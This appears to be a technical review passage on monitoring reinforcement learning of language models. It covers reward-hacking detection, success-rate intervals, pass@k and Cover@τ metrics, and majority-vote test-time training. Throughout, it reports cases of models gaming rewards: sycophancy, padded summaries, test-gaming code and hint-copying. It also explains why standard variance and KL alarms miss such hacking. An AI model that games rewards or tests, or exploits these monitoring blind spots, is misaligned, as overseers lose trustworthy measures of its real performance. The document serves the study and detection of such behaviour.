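Reward models give graded scores, so the variance no longer follows from the mean and might add information. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether these statistics could detect reward hacking in an image generator. Of the four reward models used, CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS and HP estimate how much people would like it.

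The researchers generated 50 images from the same prompt at each of five points in training. Human experts judged that hacking caused by HPS began at step 200. For each reward model, the researchers then examined the mean score, the standard deviation, and the KL divergence from a reference distribution. They concluded that neither the mean nor the standard deviation was clearly abnormal when hacking began. The KL divergence jumped for all four reward models at once, so they could not use it to tell which one was at fault.

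| Training step | ICT mean | CLIP mean | HPS mean | HP mean | CLIP standard deviation | HPS KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.784 | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.779 | 0.043 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 0.833 | 0.267 | 0.253 | 0.780 | 0.042 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 0.873 | 0.220 | 0.245 | 0.780 | 0.032 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 0.858 | 0.192 | 0.230 | 0.780 | 0.025 | 13.1 |
| 500 | 0.866 | 0.159 | 0.224 | 0.780 | 0.023 | 19.6 |

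The numbers only partly support this conclusion, because the statistics did change, though late. At step 200 the changes are small. The CLIP mean has fallen by 7%, about 2.4 times the standard error for two samples of 50 images, which someone watching four rewards at once could easily dismiss. By step 300 it has fallen by 24%, about nine times the standard error. By step 500 it has fallen by 45%, and its standard deviation has nearly halved.

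The reward scores were also hard to interpret. HPS, the reward model that the experts blamed, scored the images 12% lower by step 500 of training, whereas hacking should raise the exploited score. ICT was the only score that rose much. A falling CLIP score does not prove that images are getting worse, because CLIP agreed with human preferences only 60% of the time in the paper's own comparison. When the researchers trained on CLIP alone, the HPS and HP scores fell while CLIP's rose, so a decline in one score can reflect a conflict between rewards.

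The KL divergence was the earliest sign, but it fell back at step 300, when the researchers say hacking was already under way. For HPS, it fell below its step-100 value. An alarm that required two high readings in a row would have missed the hacking. It's hard to know how unusual such a jump in KL divergence is, because estimates from 50 images are noisy and the test followed only one prompt, with no healthy run for comparison.

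Ba and colleagues also compared three prompts at step 300 and found that the average CLIP score ranged from 0.142 to 0.296. They argue that statistics from ordinary training batches are therefore unreliable, since each batch contains different prompts. This is a real problem, but scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint solves it, and the CLIP decline in the table came from that kind of comparison. They also used the experiment to motivate their alternative, in which a vision-language model checks the images for signs of damage. The experiment gives a good reason to look at outputs, but it doesn't show that the statistics give no warning.

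### Genuine and exploitative responses with equal rewards

The mean and variance of reward cannot reveal an exploit that earns the same reward as honest work. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such exploits in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model to exploit a fixed reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognise the exploits. They studied flattering agreement with users, overlong summaries, and code that games its tests.

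Beigi and colleagues call rewards above 0.85 a "reward-blind zone" because genuine and exploitative responses overlapped so much in that range. In one comparison, 500 genuine responses had an average reward of 0.91 and 500 exploits had an average of 0.89. This small gap is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had selected the two sets to have similar rewards. The comparison does show that many exploits received the same high rewards as good responses.

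The mix of responses in this range is more informative. The plotted sample had 32 genuine responses and 74 exploits for flattery, and 2 genuine responses and 303 exploits for code. High reward therefore occurred with very different proportions of genuine responses.

Other evidence did separate the 500 genuine responses from the 500 exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the genuine responses an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score, gave them averages of 0.89 and 0.21. The auditor could tell them apart because its training examples included preferred responses that the researchers had checked against measures of true performance.

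### Averages that hide rare contexts

A problem that affects only a small part of the data can also be hard to see in the mean reward. Suppose 2% of a run's prompts involve an unusual tool, and the mean reward on those prompts falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The overall mean falls by only 0.012, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in models that call external tools, the loss, reward, entropy and overall KL divergence all stayed stable while training was becoming unstable in the text that followed tool calls. A tool's output can put the model in a situation that its reference policy would rarely have produced, so the reference policy may give very low probabilities to the tokens that the trained policy writes. Because these probabilities are the denominator of the probability ratio, a modest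 change in the policy can make the ratio very large, and a few tokens then dominate the update.

Microsoft's engineers found the problem by separating tokens written before tool calls from those written after. For each set, they tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio, because extreme values are hard to see in a mean. This percentile stayed level or fell in ordinary text but grew steadily after tool calls. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. The engineers reproduced the pattern only in small experiments and make no claim about how large the effect is in general.

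This case involved numerical instability, so it isn't direct evidence of how often averages hide reward hacking. But the same arithmetic means that an exploit that works only on prompts with a certain file type or answer format will barely move the overall mean. Separating rewards by type of prompt would make the change easier to see, though someone would still need to know the task to tell whether it was an exploit or an improvement.

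### Rules of thumb for dashboards

Published advice disagrees about which direction of change should cause concern. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* lists a significant increase in reward variance as a sign of instability. *Reward hacking proxy*, from the documentation for the monitoring tool rlwatch, treats rising variance as a sign of hacking. The tool measures baseline variance over 20 steps after a warm-up period, then issues a warning when variance reaches three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. The rationale is that rewards spread out when some responses use an exploit and others don't.

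That can happen with graded scores if an exploit earns far more than an ordinary response. The rule makes little sense for 1-or-0 rewards, whose variance peaks at 0.25 when the mean is 0.5. If the baseline mean is between about 9% and 91%, the variance can't triple, so the warning can't trigger. If the baseline is 5%, the warning triggers once the mean passes about 17%, even when all the progress is genuine. The documentation acknowledges difficulty with sparse 1-or-0 rewards and suggests a higher multiplier, but that would only make the warning trigger less often. rlwatch also tests whether rewards form two clusters, which any mixture of ones and zeros does.

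The rule would have missed the clearest case of hacking described so far. When the policy trained by Moya and colleagues learned to copy hints, the variance of its reward *fell* from 0.212 to 0.006, because the verifier eventually accepted nearly every response. The variance fell almost as far in the runs where audits prevented hacking, so a rule based on falling variance could not have distinguished hacking from its absence. The standard deviations of ICT, CLIP and HP in the image test were also lower at step 500 than at step 100.

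von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, gives the opposite advice. His guide to GRPO treats a decline in reward standard deviation as a sign that the learning signal is running out, and says a sudden drop often means the policy has found a shortcut. The first claim follows from the identity above. The second is plausible, since a shortcut that works every time makes groups silent, but mastering a skill has the same effect.

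His sample code also includes a warning that can fail if "reward_std" is calculated differently than he assumes. The code warns when this value falls below 0.05, assuming that it measures the spread within groups. If the software instead calculates it over the full batch of 1-or-0 rewards, the warning appears only when the mean is below 0.25% or above 99.75%. By then, the rewards within nearly every group will have been identical for some time.

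verl-omni's documentation suggests concern when more than half of groups stay silent, which it attributes to saturated rewards or badly matched difficulty. That is a reasonable prompt to check whether a run is wasting computation. As a test of skill it would be misleading, since the 1.7-billion-parameter run with 54% silent groups would fail it, and a larger group size might let the same policy pass.

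A second page, rlwatch's *reward drift*, covers runs whose mean reward keeps moving in one direction. According to the page, the pattern could be reward hacking or a model getting better at its task, and the detector can't distinguish the two. For both alarms, rlwatch advises reading the model's responses.

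## Separating stable skill from lucky success

### A guessing baseline

How much a success says about skill depends on how often a guess would have produced it. Suppose a question has four options and a policy picks one at random in each of eight rollouts. The chance of exactly k right answers is

C(8, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(8 − k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from eight. This guesser gets at least one right 90% of the time, so a single success is almost no evidence of skill. It gets at least six right only 0.4% of the time, which sounds safe, but in a set of 10,000 prompts about 42 would still pass a six-of-eight test by chance.

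The threshold should therefore depend on the number of prompts. The expected number of lucky passes is the number of prompts times the chance that a guesser reaches the threshold, and the threshold should be high enough to keep this product below the number one can tolerate. To expect fewer than one lucky pass across 10,000 prompts, all eight answers must be right when there are eight rollouts, since a threshold of seven would let through about four. With 64 rollouts, 31 right answers are enough. The larger sample also misses less real skill. A policy with a 90% success rate gets eight out of eight only 43% of the time, but it practically always gets at least 31 out of 64.

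The true guessing rate is often higher than 1/n, where n is the number of options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* gives the chance that flawed reasoning ends on the right option as (1 − λ)s + λ/n, where λ is the weight of random guessing and s is the policy's preference for the right option despite its flawed reasoning. Implausible wrong options raise s. If a policy can easily rule out two of four options and guesses between the others, it is right half the time, and 14% of prompts will pass the six-of-eight test. Implausible options also make training less effective. The researchers cut questions down to the right answer and one wrong answer, either the one a reference model chose least often or the one it chose most often. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on ten-option questions after training with the least-chosen wrong answers and 47.0% after training with the most-chosen ones.

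The calculation also assumes that the policy guesses independently on each rollout. A policy that always picks option C gets eight out of eight on every prompt whose answer is C. More rollouts won't reveal this, but shuffling the options between rollouts will, because the policy's success rate on those prompts then drops to 25%.

Free-form answers can be guessable too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how guessable AIME questions were by making a model answer them without writing out any reasoning. They removed questions that it got right occasionally, in less than about 5% of attempts, and kept those it usually got right, which were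 probably just easy. This left 18 of the 30 questions from 2024.

### Intervals from 8 or 64 rollouts

If k of G rollouts are right, the natural estimate of the success rate is p̂ = k/G. The textbook 95% interval around it is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/G), which relies on a normal approximation that fails for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that these intervals contain the true value too rarely. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

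[p̂ + z²/2G ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/G + z²/4G²)] / (1 + z²/G)

| Right answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 45% to 105% | 41% to 93% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 48 of 64 | 64% to 86% | 63% to 84% |
| 64 of 64 | 100% to 100% | 94% to 100% |

A perfect score on eight rollouts is thus compatible with a policy that fails nearly a third of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(k + 1, G − k + 1) distribution. For eight out of eight, it runs from 66% to 99.7%, so the choice of method matters much less than whether there are 8 or 64 rollouts.

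These intervals are for one prompt. Rollouts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so eight rollouts on each of 100 prompts are not 800 independent measurements of a policy's general ability.

### Resampling the prompts that passed

An interval also doesn't account for why a prompt was selected. Suppose a policy has a 90% success rate on 100 of 10,000 four-option prompts and guesses on the rest. About 96 of the 100 pass the six-of-eight test, as do about 42 of the other 9,900. About 30% of the selected prompts therefore passed by luck, even though each has an observed success rate of at least 75%.

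The remedy is to repeat the test on eight new rollouts for each selected prompt. About 93 of the skilled prompts pass a second time, and there is only about a one-in-six chance that any lucky prompt does. The success rate should be estimated from the new rollouts alone, because the prompts were selected for doing well on the first eight. Both samples must come from the same checkpoint. If training continues between them, it may reinforce the lucky answers, and the second sample no longer tests whether the first was luck.

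### Pass@k, Cover@τ and CoT-pass@k

Researchers usually summarise repeated attempts at a whole benchmark in one number, and the choice of number determines how much luck counts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is right. For a problem with success rate p it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. If c of n rollouts are right, the standard unbiased estimate is

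1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which is one minus the chance that k rollouts drawn from the n are all wrong. With two right answers in eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

Pass@1 is the average success rate, but pass@k hardly depends on reliability when k is large. A problem the policy solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%, and one it solves an eighth of the time has virtually the same pass@256 as one it always solves.

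Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, proposed *Cover@τ*, the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ. It separates the erratic solver, which is right half the time on every prompt, from the specialist, which is always right on half of them. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The erratic solver has a pass@8 of 0.996, against 0.5 for the specialist, while its Cover@0.8 is 0, again against 0.5. Dragoi and colleagues also proved that

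pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. When k is 256, thresholds below 1% carry 92% of the weight.

In one test, on probability problems with only about 30 different answers, the untrained model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts, but uniform guessing among 30 answers would give a pass@256 above 99.9%. On a harder version of the task, the untrained model beat the trained ones only at thresholds below about 1%, and its coverage had fallen sharply by the 2.5% threshold.

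Rankings of trained models also change. The table shows results on integration problems, in per cent, for one seven-billion-parameter model trained with three algorithms. KL-Cov is a variant designed to stop the policy's outputs from becoming alike too soon.

| Training | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
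| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

GRPO ranks first on average success and breadth, but it solves fewer problems reliably than either of the other two methods. KL-Cov is the better choice here for someone who needs dependable answers, even though its mean reward would be slightly lower.

Cover@τ needs a good estimate of each problem's success rate. With eight rollouts, a problem whose true rate is 75% has a 37% chance of clearing the 0.8 threshold. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists a stricter related metric that requires all k rollouts to be right. None of these metrics can detect memorised answers or a reliable exploit.

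*CoT-pass@k* also checks the reasoning, or "chain of thought". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a rollout as a success only if its answer is right and its reasoning is accurate and complete. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of rollouts that meet both conditions. If 16 of 64 rollouts have the right answer but only 4 also have sound reasoning, pass@8 is 91% and CoT-pass@8 is 42%.

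### The dispute over new ability

The choice of metric affects conclusions about what training does. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a smaller starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but reduces the range of problems it can solve at all.

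They also followed one GRPO run on competition mathematics. The figures are percentages.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Up to step 150, pass@1 rose almost as much on held-out problems as on training problems. After that, it rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. A reward curve would have shown steady progress throughout, although most of the later progress was specific to problems the policy had trained on.

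Because lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, Yue and colleagues read every correct response to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school mathematics, the starting model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME questions, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one ambiguous case left out. The starting model can therefore solve most of these problems with valid reasoning, but the counts don't show how many of its correct answers were lucky, because one valid solution was enough for a problem to count. The results on code showed the same crossover and are stronger evidence, since a guessed program rarely passes a test suite.

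Wen and colleagues replied that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning inflate the starting model's score. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model with its trained version on five mathematics benchmarks, using up to 1,024 rollouts per problem. An eight-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning in each response three times. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as before. Under CoT-pass@k, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 questions, which came out after the starting model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a fifth, which has many physics problems, so the support for the reply comes from the two AIME sets of 30 problems each.

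The result also depends on the grader. At large k, one grading mistake can be enough to count a problem as solved. If 100 rollouts for a problem reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the grader wrongly approves 5% of such responses, it will almost certainly approve at least one. Requiring three approvals of the same response reduces that chance to about 1% if the mistakes are independent, but a model that misjudges a solution once may make the same mistake again. The grader could also exaggerate the advantage of training by rejecting valid but terse solutions, because its instructions treat omitted steps as faults. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand and reported results for one, two or three approvals, which makes purely random grading error an unlikely explanation for the gap.

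They also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning and β the chance after flawed reasoning. If α exceeds β and groups are large, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and sound reasoning in a fifth of rollouts, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24. Yet 57% of the rewarded rollouts contain flawed reasoning, each with an advantage of +1.18. Training discourages flawed reasoning only because it fails more often than sound reasoning, so this effect disappears on prompts where flawed reasoning nearly always succeeds.

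Their own training run fits this. They sorted the training questions by whether the starting model had solved them at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, success rates on the questions the starting model had solved were mostly close to 1, but a substantial fraction of the correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. The high success rates therefore ruled out blind guessing but did not show that the model's method was sound.

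Later work weakens the claim that training adds nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of this change is sampling noise, since a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time. In a more persuasive second experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right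 one.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one may be unclear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success rates multiply along a chain of steps. If a solution needs 30 steps and the policy gets each right 70% of the time, its pass@256 is 0.6%. At 90% per step, its pass@256 is above 99.9%, although the policy has learned no new kind of step.

The dispute matters less for judging competence than it first appears. A policy whose success rate on a type of problem rises from 5% to 95% has become far more competent, even if the starting model could have found the same solutions with enough attempts. The important questions are whether the gain holds on new problems and whether it consists of better reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer anywhere it appeared in the required box format raised the starting model's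 scores on every benchmark, which suggests that part of the apparent gain from short training runs comes from learning how to present an answer.

### Rewarded answers that don't lead to learning

On some problems, rewarding a lucky answer during training doesn't make it more common. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems on which a model initially succeeded less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the policy earned reward on it at least once during training but still scored below 10% on 32 fresh samples at the end.

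A problem with a true success rate of 20% would meet the final criterion by chance about 9% of the time. To reduce this noise, the researchers trained each model three times and kept only problems that received the same label in every run. Of the hard problems, 30% were unlearnable for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 22% and 17% were unlearnable for two models with 3 billion parameters.

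The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems persisted even when the researchers reused earlier successes so that every group of eight had exactly one correct rollout. It also persisted when they loosened the clipping, removed the KL penalty, and tried groups of 64.

Poor reasoning behind correct answers likely explains why some problems are unlearnable. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored the reasoning in correct responses from 0 to 5. Scores for unlearnable problems were much lower from the start, and the gap widened as reasoning on learnable problems improved. In one example, the model being trained had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a square, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied that by an unexplained 1/8 to get the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing this response doesn't teach the model a method it could use on another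 problem, or even on another attempt at the same one.

Per-prompt reward histories can help reviewers choose which prompts to read. A prompt that keeps earning occasional rewards while its success rate stays flat is a good candidate. A later rise in that rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy has learned the skill. When Chen, He and Zhao trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems increased sharply while performance on held-out problems fell, which looks more like memorisation than delayed understanding.

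The researchers attribute the problem to flawed internal representations, because the gradients from correct answers to unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The study covers only mathematics and small models, so the share of unlearnable problems could be quite different in a large model. The quality scores also come from a single model grader.

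### Error signals inside the model

Scores for written reasoning depend on what the policy writes down. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) instead examined the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 13 checkpoints from step 200 to step 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They inserted an arithmetic error into the model's correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the error from the activations.

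Bangera and Gupta measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with an error above a random one without. Chance is 0.5. For errors made by adding 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the uncertainty in each measurement. Two other types of error gave equally flat results. The method could detect change elsewhere, since a probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer, though it was near chance in the intermediate steps. Over the same period, pass@1 on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that training changed how the model selects its output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

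They also conclude too much from a rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The test used 128 problems, so the model solved only three more, and the first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The probes test only whether information about an error is present, and the model may not use it. The gain was also only 3.3 points, on one small model and one kind of task, which leaves little improvement for any internal change to explain.

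## Agreement between answers and the entropy of the policy

Calculating a success rate requires some way to mark the answers. Software can track agreement and entropy even for questions that have no answer key, because both are calculated from the policy's own outputs. *Agreement* is how often repeated rollouts end in the same final answer. *Entropy* is how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Both show how concentrated the policy's behaviour is, but concentration does not by itself show skill, because a policy can be just as concentrated on a wrong answer as on a right one.

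### The modal-answer fraction

Suppose eight rollouts for 127 × 84 give 10,668 five times, 10,568 twice and 10,658 once. The modal answer is the most common one, and the *modal-answer fraction* is the share of rollouts that give it, here 5/8. *Majority voting* takes the modal answer as the policy's final answer. Despite the name, that answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half.

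If a policy is right more than half the time, its modal-answer fraction over many rollouts equals its success rate. If it is right less than half the time, the two numbers can be far apart. A policy that gives the same wrong answer every time because it forgets to carry a digit has a modal-answer fraction of 1 and a success rate of 0.

Small groups exaggerate agreement. If a policy gives two answers equally often, each answer's true fraction is 0.5, but the expected fraction for the most common answer in a sample is 0.64 in a group of eight and 0.57 in a group of 32. Agreement is therefore comparable between two runs only if they use the same group size.

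Agreement also differs a lot between prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 rollouts from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters for each of 83 competition problems. Some groups were nearly unanimous, and others were split among many answers.

### Why more votes can't correct a wrong majority

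Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The answer the policy gives most often in the long run may be wrong, which they call *population-majority bias*. Or that answer may be right but lose the vote in a particular sample, which they call *finite-rollout variation*.

In the case of two possible answers, let B be 1 if the long-run favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote among m rollouts picks something other than the long-run favourite. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

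U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When the favourite is right, U equals V, so sampling noise is the only source of error. When the favourite is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and the vote is right only if noise happens to overturn the favourite. More rollouts make V smaller. If p is the chance that one rollout is right, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

Suppose the policy answers yes-or-no questions about products and gets a particular one right 40% of the time, so p is 0.1 below a half. With 65 rollouts, V is at most exp(−1.3), or 0.27, so the vote is wrong with probability at least 0.73. With 257 rollouts, V is at most 0.006, and the vote is wrong with probability at least 0.99. The exact binomial probabilities of a wrong vote are higher than these bounds.

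| Rollouts | Minimum chance of a wrong majority, from the inequality | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 65 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 257 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The results reverse for a policy that is right 60% of the time, whose vote is right 73% of the time with nine rollouts and 95% of the time with 65. Voting thus amplifies whichever answer the policy already favours. The modal-answer fraction can't be used to distinguish the two policies, because it has the same distribution for both at every sample size and settles near 0.6. Wang and colleagues describe the fraction as a proxy for how stable the vote is and note that it doesn't determine whether the answer is right. They add that nobody can generally identify a wrong long-run favourite without outside information, which agrees with what Moya and colleagues proved about the reward record.

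With more than two possible answers, the result of a vote depends as much on how the errors are distributed as on how common they are. Suppose a policy writes the correct answer, 10,668, in 30% of rollouts and spreads its mistakes evenly over twenty other numbers, each with a 3.5% share. A vote among 64 rollouts will almost always pick 10,668. If the policy still writes 10,668 in 30% of rollouts but drops a carry and writes 10,568 in 45%, the vote will usually pick 10,568, and with enough rollouts it will practically always do so.

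### Training on the majority answer

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) uses the vote in place of known answers. For each unlabelled question, it samples a group of rollouts and takes the most common answer as a *pseudo-label*. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The policy update itself is the usual one. Developers can therefore adapt a model to new questions without paying anyone to label them.

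If the rollouts that vote on the answer are also the ones rewarded for matching it, a group's mean reward is the fraction of its rollouts that give the most common answer. A rising reward curve therefore shows only that answers are becoming more alike. Once all the rollouts for a prompt agree, the group provides no learning signal.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of how rewarding the majority answer can reinforce a wrong one. In a group of 32 rollouts, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and 4 give other wrong answers. GRPO gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each of the others, including the 10 right ones, −1.13. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, which increases its lead in the next vote.

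Wang and colleagues observed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the questions of AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American competition. The average modal-answer fraction rose steadily towards 1 while accuracy fell to zero, and the pseudo-labels were nearly all wrong throughout. The run is good evidence that agreement can become almost complete without competence. It does little to show that training on votes destroys competence, because the untrained model had scored only 0.8% and had little accuracy to lose.

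The same study's results on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, are better evidence of damage. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 32 rollouts per question, before and after training on majority votes.

| Qwen2.5 model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | MMLU-Pro maths before | MMLU-Pro maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 50.7 | 62.3 | 39.5 | 10.9 |
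| 3 billion parameters | 63.5 | 70.9 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 74.0 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 76.1 |

The smallest model gained about 12 points on MATH-500 and lost about 29 on MMLU-Pro. Starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest model started at 50.7% on MATH-500 and improved, while the middle one started at 53.6% on MMLU-Pro and declined. A possible reason is that wrong answers concentrate on a few options in multiple-choice questions but vary more in free-form ones.

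Wrong favourites may not account for all the damage either. Wang and colleagues designed an alternative that makes more cautious updates when agreement is weak and replays earlier unanimous answers if a later vote contradicts them. With this method, the two smaller models scored 45.3% and 64.7% on MMLU-Pro, higher than before training. The method reduces the effect of noise in the votes but can't correct a wrong favourite, so noise may have caused much of the decline, although the two methods also use different training objectives. On AIME25, the smallest model collapsed under the alternative too.

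Noise matters more during training than in a single vote because its effects accumulate. If a policy is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among nine rollouts is wrong 27% of the time. Each wrong vote makes the policy less likely to give the right answer, so a few in a row early in the run can make the wrong answer the more likely one.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this early period. It follows a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH-500 problems that it answered wrongly by the end of training. On these problems, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of the run. The decline is partly due to selecting only problems that ended with wrong answers. The starting figure is more informative because it shows that the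 right answer was often the most common one before training shifted the model away from it. Once the model had shifted to a wrong answer, it rarely returned to the right one. The shift came sooner on harder datasets and was milder in stronger models.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds the same pattern of early success and later collapse in a wider set of methods that take the reward from a model's own outputs. It attributes the pattern to training that sharpens the model's initial distribution. It also reports that small datasets prevent the collapse and that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning.

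Training on incorrect votes can improve a policy because most of the rewards can still be right. Suppose 6 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer and the other 26 all give different wrong answers. The 6 get an undeserved reward, but the 26 correctly get none, so 81% of the rewards are right and training still discourages most of the errors. A rise in test scores after training on votes therefore doesn't show that the votes were right. Some models improve even under random rewards.

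### Votes compared with true labels

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. Agreement, measured as the fraction of sampled answers that matched the most common one, rose in both runs, but much faster with majority-vote labels. Accuracy in the majority-vote run levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its upper limit.

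The final scores differed widely. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over 16 repeats for separate runs on three problem sets.

| Problems | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

The researchers tested the models on their training problems, so the last column includes whatever the model memorised from the true answers. Yang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The 40-point gap on AIME 2024 therefore doesn't measure skill that voting failed to teach. The agreement curves are more useful for judging a run. Agreement rises with or without true labels, so a rise can't show whether a policy was trained on them.

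Yang and colleagues call the problem "consistency reward hacking" and try to limit it by giving less weight to prompts whose rollouts produce very few distinct answers. This weighting, together with a voting method that uses the model's confidence, raised the AIME 2024 score from 22.1% to 23.5%. Discouraging agreement can keep a policy from settling too early, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

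### Difficulty and false majorities

False majorities are probably more common on harder problems. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) did not count them by difficulty in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on majority votes and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest).

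| MATH-500 level | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 47.0% |

If training has made the model's answers to each problem nearly unanimous, its error rate is close to the share of problems on which it has settled on a wrong answer. On that assumption, the majority answer would be wrong on about 5% of the easiest problems and 53% of the hardest. These figures are approximate because the model may not be unanimous on every problem.

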